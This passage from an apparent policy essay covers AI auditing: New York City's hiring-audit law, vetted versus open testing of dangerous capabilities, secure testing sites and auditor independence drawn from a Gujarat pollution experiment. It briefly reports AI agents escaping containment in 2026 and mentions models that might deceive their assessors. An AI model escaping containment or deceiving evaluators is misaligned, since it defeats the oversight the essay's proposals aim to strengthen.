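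Developers have not always agreed that auditors need this much access. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a decent case for black-box testing as the minimum for any audit. Such testing works on any type of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and shows what the system actually does, which may be quite different from what the company's documents describe. Measuring a salary gap or an impact ratio depends mostly on observing that behavior.

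Calculating the impact ratio requires the race and sex of real applicants, which even full access to the model would not provide. If anyone has that information, the employer does.

### New York City requires an audit

New York City tried to put the fairness researchers' kind of audit into law. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people. Each year they must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. They must also publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

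For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet that description, so those that posted nothing didn't necessarily break the law. Two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. The paper calls the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether there should have been one.

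A company with a bad ratio might also reasonably prefer the fine to publishing. At one violation a day, it would pay at most $547,500 a year, while publishing could expose it to a discrimination case that might cost far more.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the finding in *Null Compliance* that nearly all ratios were above 0.8, because one audit may report dozens of ratios.

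Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so none of those low ratios put an employer in breach of it. The retailer with a ratio of 0.67 could publish it, change nothing and still comply, though other discrimination laws would apply.

High ratios were not very reassuring either, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose an employer advances 160 of 400 women and 176 of 400 men, which gives a ratio of 0.91. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would fall from 40% to 32% and the ratio to 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues did this worst-case calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the others.

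Some audits had little to do with the employer. The law lets auditors combine data from many employers, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. If there isn't enough real data, auditors may use test data, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that the city's guidance also seems to combine results for different jobs. Suppose a company advances 10 of 100 women and 60 of 300 men for engineering jobs, and 90 of 300 women and 30 of 100 men for sales jobs. Women advance at half the rate of men in engineering and at the same rate in sales. Combining the jobs hides the disparity in engineering, because 25% of women and 22.5% of men advance overall, a ratio of 0.9.

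The required audits cover only sex and race or ethnicity, not age or disability, so a tool could reject every applicant over 60 and still produce excellent ratios. Gerchick and colleagues cite *Auditing Work* (2024) for evidence that industry lobbying influenced the omission.

Enforcement was also weak. The state comptroller called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city had received two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising when applicants can't tell whether the law covers the tool that rejected them.

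The agency responsible now has a more determined commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, who rejected Facebook's excuse for suspending the New York University researchers in 2021, took the post this year and has more money and staff. Levine may get more employers to publish audits, but can't make those audits measure anything the law left out.

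The four-fifths guideline, which measures unequal results, may be losing force. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, a federal memo argued in June 2026 that enforcing the law against such results without proof of intent contradicts the main federal statute on job discrimination. Fairness researchers have the better-established standard, but they too depend on the government's willingness to use it.

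### Could both groups use one standard?

Several recent proposals would widen what an audit covers. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) takes its method from accounting. The auditor first writes down the criteria, then collects evidence on whether the company meets each one. Applied to the New York law, the framework adds checks on how the company governs the tool and assesses its risks. For the retailer, these checks might show whether anyone was responsible for noticing a ratio of 0.67.

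Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, examine a system from the decision to build it to the monitoring of its results. They interview everyone from managers to the people the system affects, and grade the work against a table of good practice. In trials on a company's document-labeling tool and a public agency's housing-allocation tool, they found problems specific to each. This is encouraging, but neither trial shows how well the method would work on a model that might deceive its assessor.

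Kim and colleagues use "audit" only for checking a system's results and call the wider examination "assurance". Brundage and colleagues call the wider examination an audit and use "assurance levels" to grade how far outsiders can trust it. A company could therefore pass an audit in the narrow sense and advertise it to people who assume it means the wider examination.

Fairness specialists also sometimes disagree among themselves. When an outside monitor examined the lending company Upstart, the two sides could not agree on how to decide whether a less discriminatory model was available, and in particular on how to treat statistical uncertainty. A single pass mark for bias, deception and weapons risk is not a realistic goal if one lender and one monitor can't settle the method for one kind of loan.

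A shared way of reporting audits is much more realistic. Bogen wants auditors to disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version they tested, and to decide before a numerical test what result would cause concern. Casper and colleagues want them to disclose what access they had. None of this requires the groups to agree about which risks matter most. The hiring assistant's report could list the impact ratio and the 300 trials on separate lines, each with the name of whoever chose the test. If the line for age discrimination were blank, the retailer would know that nobody had checked for it.

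In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* grouped audits, evaluations and verification as "third-party AI assessment". It cited the New York law as an example of a law too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much, and warned that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. A seal that said only "independently audited" could easily have that effect.

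## Open testing or vetted testing of dangerous capabilities

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure whether a model can help with serious harm, such as biological weapons or major cyberattacks. A model that fails such a test may give the tester that help, so people who otherwise agree about outside testing disagree about who should run these tests. Developers and some people in safety organizations want to admit only vetted testers, while supporters of the 2024 safe harbor want to let many more people take part.

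### Why check testers first?

A biologist testing whether a model will help make a virus more dangerous may type the same question as someone who intends to make one. Klyman and colleagues, who support the safe harbor, accept that someone may therefore have to review exemptions in advance.

Test results can be dangerous even when the tester is honest. A report on an ordinary software flaw is mostly harmless once everyone has repaired the flaw, but correct instructions for making a toxin remain correct after the developer has fixed the model. A thief could get them from any copy, which may be on the tester's laptop, in a university's backups or in a draft shared among colleagues.

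A broad exemption could also protect people it was not meant to cover. A rival company could collect a model's answers to many thousands of questions and train its own model to imitate them. In the developer's logs, these requests might look like those from the salary experiment by Born and colleagues. Developers can slow such copying by capping the number of requests, but Klyman and colleagues want the technical safe harbor to keep those caps from obstructing research.

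With the strongest hacking models, a criminal might not need to defeat any safeguard. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to selected customers that November. The model wrote working exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in, for 948 known Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model using the same tools. OpenAI rated the new model's hacking ability Critical, up from High for its predecessor. Someone who got access by posing as a researcher could cause a lot of damage before OpenAI noticed.

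### Why let more people in?

Vetting limits which researchers can test a model for dangerous capabilities, but attackers don't need permission to try. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) makes the developers' case for vetting. It says assessors should receive only the information they need, and only after showing they can protect it. But it also concedes that expert teams can overlook new attacks, and that the most dangerous ones may come to light only after release, when many different adversaries start attacking the model.

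The value of a crowd depends on how the testers differ. Suppose a model has one dangerous flaw, and each of 50 vetted specialists has a 5% chance of finding it. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

For 1,000 less skilled testers with a 0.5% chance each, it is

1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 99%.

The crowd may be worth the extra risk even though these numbers show little benefit from it, because specialists with similar training tend to miss the same things. If the flaw appears only in Amharic and none of the 50 specialists speaks it, they have no chance of finding it, while a few Amharic speakers in the crowd might find it within a week.

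Vetting tends to create this kind of blind spot, because a program that requires a known employer and a secure office will admit similar people. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* lists 11 launch partners for Anthropic's restricted hacking model, including Apple, Cisco, Google and JPMorganChase. All 11 are headquartered in the United States. Anthropic had good reason to start with organizations that maintain important software, but they would be poorly suited to finding out how a model fails in Ethiopia.

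When a company vets researchers, it also chooses its critics, which was one of the main complaints in the 2024 letter. It can cite safety to turn away a hostile researcher, who has no way to check whether that was the real reason.

Most of the applicants that vetting turns away will probably be honest. Suppose 2,000 people apply to test a model and 20 of them mean harm. If vetting rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the honest ones, it stops 18 malicious people and turns away 198 honest testers. That tradeoff would make no sense for a test of biased advice, because a malicious tester could do nothing with the result. For a test involving a pandemic virus, stopping the 18 might well be worth it, and the two who got through would be a bigger concern than the 198 turned away.

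### Sorting tests by the harm they could do

A tiered system tries to avoid applying one rule to both tests. Somebody first asks what the worst result of a test would be, then sets conditions to match:

| Worst plausible result | Example | Who may run the test | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unfair or embarrassing answer | Asking for salary advice under different names | Anyone with an account | Everything, immediately |
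| A flaw that others could exploit until somebody fixes it | A chatbot that leaks private files | Anyone who follows the disclosure rules | Details after the repair |
| A working attack on real software | Checking whether a model can write an exploit | People who have proved their identity and accept monitoring | Details after the software's owner has repaired it |
| Serious help with a weapon that could kill many people | Checking a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses | A few specialists in a secure setting | The conclusion, without the instructions |

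A tester who expected a harmless answer and got a dangerous one would stop, report it and continue only under the stricter rules.

This would leave most fairness research open. Deciding who assigns the levels is difficult because a developer could classify an embarrassing test as hazardous, and a cautious official could do the same with every question that mentions a disease. A test of whether a chatbot gives Black patients worse advice about infections belongs in the first row, although a crude filter might put it in the last.

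Developers' filters are fairly crude. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, because the skills that help a defender repair a flaw also help a criminal exploit it. The company is still trying to reduce how often these filters block people who are merely writing secure code.

### Verified access in 2026

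Both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved security professionals use models with fewer restrictions. Applicants must explain their work and pass the company's checks. According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), members of Anthropic's program accept closer monitoring in exchange for weaker filters. Anthropic also requires them to let it retain their data so that it can investigate misuse.

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* sets out who may apply for each of its three tiers. A Korean summary of the program, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), explains that higher tiers bring fewer blocks but stricter identity checks and security requirements. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers:

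| Tier | Who can apply | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals, including independent researchers and bug hunters | Security monitoring, responding to break-ins and analyzing malicious software |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized attacks that test a system's defenses |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations | Work that needs the fewest blocks |
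| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Defenders | Finding flaws, reviewing code and checking repairs with general-purpose models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Defenders doing more advanced work | Proving that attackers could use a flaw, with models trained for security |

In 2025, OpenAI announced a similar biology program for vetted life-science institutions. People who want to test its biology safeguards by trying to break them have to go through its private bounty program.

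A bug hunter who works alone can apply for Anthropic's first tier. But a freelancer whom a hospital hires to attack its network can't get the second tier as an individual, even with the hospital's written permission.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that before these tiers existed, many defenders had complained of frequent refusals from the leading models. In testing, the model OpenAI offered them in August answered 95% of requests for advanced security work. OpenAI also let companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build its models into their own security products. A small competitor that OpenAI rejected would therefore lose business as well as research time. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) had described how AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

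These programs also do less for outside research on AI than they might appear to, because they let members use a model to test other software. Anthropic says its usage policy still applies in full, so a member who wanted to attack Claude's own safeguards would presumably need separate permission. A fairness researcher has no obvious tier to apply for, and would mostly be better off with an ordinary account that the company promised not to close.

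### What the limited releases achieved

Anthropic tried a much stricter version first. On April 7, 2026, it gave selected companies access to its unreleased Claude Mythos model so that they could prepare their defenses (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). The program, Project Glasswing, began with about 50 organizations and later expanded to roughly 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security criteria.

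The partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). That is more than 1,000 a day, so a small vetted group can find many software flaws. But finding them is only part of the work, and Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the program had not yet reduced the risk enough.

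The restrictions were also imperfect. An article in Just Security, a legal and policy journal, expressed relief that Anthropic had held Mythos back, but noted reports that a group of unauthorized users had gained access to it. Such a leak weakens the case for vetting only slightly, because a few intruders can do less harm than everyone could if access were open.

In June the US government took over some of the decisions about who gets access. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, a government directive led the company to suspend access for all its customers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, attributes the directive to national security concerns and a disagreement over a jailbreak that adversaries might exploit.

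Critics thought the government was restricting capabilities that attackers could get elsewhere. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, helped coordinate a letter to officials arguing that models of this class were good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws, as Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* recounts. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* cites a UK AISI simulation of a multi-step cyberattack, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed in two of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. With so few attempts, a difference of one is very weak evidence of which model is better. The same article mentions strong Chinese models that anyone could download, but accepts that restrictions buy some time.

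On June 26, the Commerce Department allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). The same day, ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that OpenAI was restricting GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a LessWrong post, complained that more than 100 American institutions had Mythos back while the public had neither Fable nor Sol. By October, Anthropic listed a newer version of Fable among its generally available models.

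The effects on outside testing got less attention. While Fable was unavailable, a researcher measuring its racial bias lost access, although the government's concern was hacking. And if a disputed jailbreak can take a product off the market, its developer has a new reason to stop outsiders from looking for jailbreaks.

### Secure rooms, government testers and delayed reports

Another way to admit more testers is to control where they work. In a secure facility, testers leave their phones and laptops outside and use a computer with no internet connection. Before they leave, a reviewer checks their notes and removes anything dangerous. Someone without a well-known employer could use such a facility if their travel were paid for.

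The Frontier Model Forum says the field still has to develop secure environments for testing dangerous capabilities. The difficulty became clear in summer 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI all disclosed, within a few weeks, serious failures to contain AI agents (LawAI, 2026). In one, OpenAI's agents escaped and reached Hugging Face. A secure testing environment therefore has to contain the model as well as keep the results secret. A university lab with a small budget would probably find containment harder than those four organizations did, which is a good argument for having only a few sites.

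Government institutes can run such sites. They can employ people with security clearances, who know things about weapons that a company's staff may not. They can also give several companies' models the same test, as UK AISI did with its cyberattack simulation. When a government institute runs the tests, the choice of tester isn't left entirely to the developer, although the developer usually still has to agree to provide the model. The main weakness is that governments choose which risks to study. Since 2025 the American institute has had instructions to concentrate on national security, so it is unlikely to invite a researcher who wants to study discrimination.

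The last option is to delay publication. The usual 90-day delay assumes that the owner can repair a flaw in that time. That is less likely when a model finds thousands of flaws and a volunteer who maintains a small program in the evenings receives 40 reports at once. No delay would be long enough for instructions that could help make a biological weapon.

A tester could instead split the report. The public part would give the model's name, the type of danger, how often the model gave serious help and whether the developer had fixed the problem. The questions and answers would go only to the developer and a government institute, so the developer would not hold the only copy. Readers would have to trust whoever had seen the unpublished part, as they do with METR's redacted reports.

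### Images that are illegal to make

Some tests are illegal whatever the tester's reasons. US federal law bans producing or knowingly possessing sexual abuse images of children, including computer-generated images that look real, and has no general exception for research. A person who ends up with one or two such images has a defense to a possession charge if they promptly destroy them or report them to the police, but a proper test of an image generator might produce dozens. Neither a place in a trusted-tester program nor a developer's promise not to sue would be a defense.

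The law therefore stops honest people, including the developer's own staff, from directly testing whether a model will produce such images, although criminals can find out by trying. Researchers have instead looked for indirect evidence. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched a large public collection of training images using digital fingerprints of known abuse material. This let the team identify suspected images without looking at them, and child-protection specialists in Canada helped confirm more than 1,000. The method shows what a model may have learned from, but not what it will produce or whether its safeguards work.

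In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test directly, under set conditions, whether models can generate child sexual abuse material. The proposal also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The foundation had recorded 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024.

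Authorizing a few organizations to run this test increases the number of people who can legally run it, because it was previously a crime. Vetting usually has the opposite effect, as when a chatbot that was open to everyone is restricted to a few authorized testers. Hardly anyone in the safe-harbor campaign has argued that the public should be free to run this test.

An American state could authorize testers under its own criminal law, but they would still risk federal prosecution. Only Congress could give them reliable protection across the country.

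### A lawsuit over the secret rules

The US government has its own vetted testing system, but the public knows very little about it. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary 30-day review of very capable models before release, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The government may classify the benchmarks used to decide which models qualify. Developers of those models are supposed to work with the government and "select trusted partners" to strengthen cybersecurity.

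Officials finished the detailed framework around the beginning of August. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that they still had not published it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only.

On September 1 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued the White House cyber director's office and three other parts of the government for the records. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues on the nonprofit's behalf that officials are deciding which companies may release products and which customers may use them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. Protect Democracy supports rigorous testing of frontier models but wants to know how the government does it.

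The first response came quickly and included 132 pages, though Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that it revealed very little. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework, its legal basis, the list of trusted partners and the terms of a related clearinghouse. On October 30 the government withheld everything it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) went through the index:

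- One record was the seven-page framework, dated July 31.
- One was a draft executive order, which the government cited as the record of its legal authority.
- The other 28 were messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could use a model before its release.

The government argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security and that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists. The second argument suggests that companies still had a large say in who got early access. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these arguments in the documents it reviewed.

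There are decent reasons to keep some of this secret. A list of every organization with early access to a powerful hacking model would help foreign spies choose targets. But the government could publish the selection criteria, the number of partners and a way to appeal without naming the partners. Researchers outside the system currently can't tell whether it includes any universities, or whether anyone has tested a covered model for harms other than hacking.

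Secrecy also favors companies that already know the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a left-right coalition wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to some of the models it most needs to test.

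Even a successful lawsuit may take too long to help testers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports a record backlog of federal records requests and an average wait of 171 days for a simple request to the Education Department. A developer could release several models in that time.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The two sides disagree partly about measurable facts. The most useful experiment would give the same model to the specialists a company normally invites and to a larger, more varied group of registered testers from many countries. Both groups would report privately to an independent body, which would count the serious flaws that only one group had found. If the larger group found almost nothing new, the case for including more varied testers would be much weaker for that kind of test. If it kept finding dangerous failures in languages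 the specialists did not speak, companies would have trouble defending the practice of inviting only a few specialists.

The independent body would also need to know how often testers abuse their access. Companies could report how many verified members they had caught misusing a model or leaking its answers, and how serious the damage was. A low count would be some evidence that abuse is rare, though careful criminals might have avoided detection. Planting harmless fake secrets in some answers and watching for them elsewhere would help catch leaks.

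For weapons, the need for vetting depends mainly on how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Researchers can measure this by giving harmless laboratory tasks to two groups of beginners, one with the model and one with only books and the internet. Strict vetting protects very little if the group with the model does no better, but if it does much better, even a few malicious testers become a serious problem. The result could change with each new model, so researchers would have to repeat the trial.

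The value of a restriction also depends on how long it keeps an ability away from attackers. A year's head start could give defenders time to repair important software, but two weeks would achieve little and still exclude thousands of honest testers. UK AISI could estimate the delay by comparing restricted models with the best downloadable ones on the same tasks, though it would need far more than 10 attempts per model.

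These measurements would show how many honest researchers are excluded for each dangerous person stopped, but not how many it is fair to exclude. Anthropic and OpenAI could start by publishing how many people apply for each tier, how many they reject and which countries those people live in.

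## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

A developer that wants an outside assessment usually chooses the assessor and negotiates the terms, and often pays the bill. An assessor that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be. Working for free removes only part of the problem, because the assessor still needs the developer to give it access next time.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists other ways an assessor can get too close to a company. Its staff may have worked at an AI company and still own shares they can't yet sell, or they may hope to work at one later. These ties can affect an assessment even if nobody lies, because an assessor can choose an easier test or describe a bad result gently.

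Arthur Andersen, the usual cautionary example, earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and overlooked signs of fraud. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites evidence that is more useful than a single scandal for judging auditors in general. It comes from a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one charging the companies and the other charging investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business to lose.

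### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence comes from an experiment that Duflo and colleagues ran in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, many of the state's dirtier factories had needed a yearly pollution audit. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke.

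The low prices suggested that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees.

For two years from 2009, the researchers and the state regulator changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
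- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges rechecked readings at both groups of plants. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

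| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor and a fund paid |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-particle readings just under the limit, according to the auditor | 73% | 39% |
| Smoke-particle readings just under the limit, according to the recheck | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that falsely put the plant within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that could not replace them. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore do not explain the difference.

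Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator could impose serious penalties, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that in 2015 the regulator issued guidelines requiring random assignment.

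The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show what random assignment would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues think the parts reinforce one another, as they would in this example of an AI assessor, which uses invented numbers. Suppose the assessor expects to earn $10 million from a developer over several years, and a harsh report brings a 30% chance of losing that work. Honesty then costs it $3 million on average. If somebody also rechecks one assessment in five, and an assessor caught being lenient loses $10 million of other work, leniency costs $2 million on average, so the assessor still earns more by being lenient. If an outside body assigned and paid the assessor, honesty would cost it nothing, and the same rechecks would be enough to make leniency less profitable.

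### Would it work for AI?

Gujarat already had two safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Both rules applied to the plants where auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as clean. Certifying and rotating AI auditors may therefore achieve little if the developer still chooses and pays them.

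AI audits would be harder to recheck. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it, and AI assessors mostly lack both. A developer may also update its model between two checks, so it would have to keep a copy of the version that the first team tested. A second team could most easily check a narrow result, such as an impact ratio or the share of runs in which a model lied.

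A regulator could also test the auditors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the person monitoring it reports the change. For AI, the regulator could plant a hidden flaw in a model and see whether the assessor reports it. An assessor that failed to report it might be lenient or just not very good, and the public would want to know in either case.

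Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. In Gujarat, 42 firms took part in the first year. Few organizations can test whether a frontier model deceives its supervisors, and they have different skills. If there were only three candidates, each would expect to be assigned the same developer again soon. For frontier models, random assignment probably matters less than having someone other than the developer pay and preventing the developer from refusing the assessor.

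### Who pays the assessors now?

Developers, donors and governments fund assessments of frontier models. METR took no payment for its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, and UK AISI is publicly funded, but neither arrangement gives the assessor a right of access. The Frontier Model Forum expects developers to bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, so the developer judges what is useful.

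Donations are also too unpredictable and too small to support the field, according to Koivula and Tlaie. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, describes AI assurance as "dramatically under-resourced" in its *Congressional Briefing*. Donors also have their own priorities, so one who fears human extinction may pay for tests of deception but have no interest in testing salary advice.

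Legally required fairness audits have a similar problem. An employer covered by New York City's hiring law can hire its own auditor, much as a Gujarat factory could.

### A common fund or a clearinghouse

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for a company spending $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel.

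This would stop a developer from rewarding one friendly assessor. The companies together could still pressure the fund, because they could stop contributing. Critics may also be suspicious because the plan would have the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, start the fund and supply the first money.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a larger role for the government. A federal clearinghouse would use fees from companies that opted in to accredit auditing firms, oversee them and assign them to audits. This is closer to the Gujarat system, but a company with something to hide could decline to join. Making the fees and audits mandatory would prevent that.

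The federation prefers accredited private auditors partly because it expects recent Supreme Court decisions to make federal agencies more open to partisan influence. A government clearinghouse might face the same influence. A president who can redirect the American testing institute could also tell a clearinghouse to stop assigning audits that check for discrimination.

The think tank interface wants the European Union's AI Office to accredit evaluators, and it wants public grants to help them get started. Grants would make evaluators less dependent on developers, though a government that disliked their findings could cut the grants.

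### What evaluators asked for in September 2026

Fairness researchers and safety organizations partly agree on how to protect an auditor's independence. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter about assessors who work inside frontier companies. Joy Buolamwini and Miranda Bogen signed it, as did Charles Foster of METR and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, all in a personal capacity. Johnson (2026) reported more than 200 signatories in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

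They ask for at least the following:

- **Money:** A developer should not own or govern the assessor, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings.
- **Publication:** The assessor keeps full editorial control. The company gets a limited time to redact, and only to protect critical interests such as privacy, security and intellectual property.
- **Retaliation:** The assessor has reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.
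- **Disagreement:** Companies admit several assessors, who can disclose where they disagree with one another or with the staff.
- **Access:** Assessors see what senior employees doing similar work would see, and can speak directly to the board.

These conditions would help, but the letter still lets the developer choose its assessors and doesn't rule out a fixed fee. In Gujarat, the reformers changed both who chose the auditor and how the auditor was paid. The exception for intellectual property could also be broad. Anthropic might have used it to defend many of its cuts to METR's report, since it said the details could help other developers.

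The letter calls for both independent audits and legal protection, but the protection would cover only embedded assessors. It supports broader access for other independent researchers but proposes no safe harbor for them. Someone with an ordinary chatbot account would still depend on the promises that the 2024 campaign requested.

### Should auditors need a license?

Auditors may need supervision too. After Enron, the United States set up a private nonprofit board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the conflict of interest remains, but the board limits the damage.

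Fairness researchers have cautiously supported something similar for AI. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed and interviewed people who audit algorithms. They recommended mandatory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, and formal evaluation of auditors, which might include accreditation. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Raji and colleagues, compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and the environment, and concluded that audits were unlikely to hold companies to account without well-designed institutions around them.

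Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 auditing specialists for *Going pro?*. The specialists broadly agreed that an auditor needs technical knowledge, an understanding of the law and experience in managing risk, but they disagreed about who should accredit auditors. Some thought that standards tended to limit what an auditor looked at. The paper suggests separate certification tracks, so that an expert in hiring discrimination would not have to learn how to contain a rogue AI agent.

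Requiring a license for all audits could harm fairness research. ProPublica's reporters and Buolamwini, then a graduate student, produced two of the field's best-known audits without anyone's approval. Koivula and Tlaie would require assessors to have a record in red teaming and strong internal security, and a newsroom might lack both. Auditors should therefore need a license only for inside access or for audits the law requires, not for testing a product from outside. A registry of auditors, such as California's new one, would be safer for outside researchers if those not on it could still test and publish.

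### A place for the people affected

Costanza-Chock and colleagues also want the people most likely to be harmed to take part in audits, because they may know about problems that an engineer would miss. Someone who claims housing benefits might notice that the software keeps rejecting people who have recently moved, and could then tell the auditor to test for that.

The September letter asks companies to bring in different viewpoints and expertise but doesn't specifically mention affected communities. This is partly because the work is different. A tenants' group would have little to add to testing whether a model can escape from a computer, and a company would be reluctant to show the group its security systems. When a risk affects everybody, it is also unclear whom to invite. But how much of that risk to accept isn't a technical question, and developers and their assessors have no special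 right to answer it.

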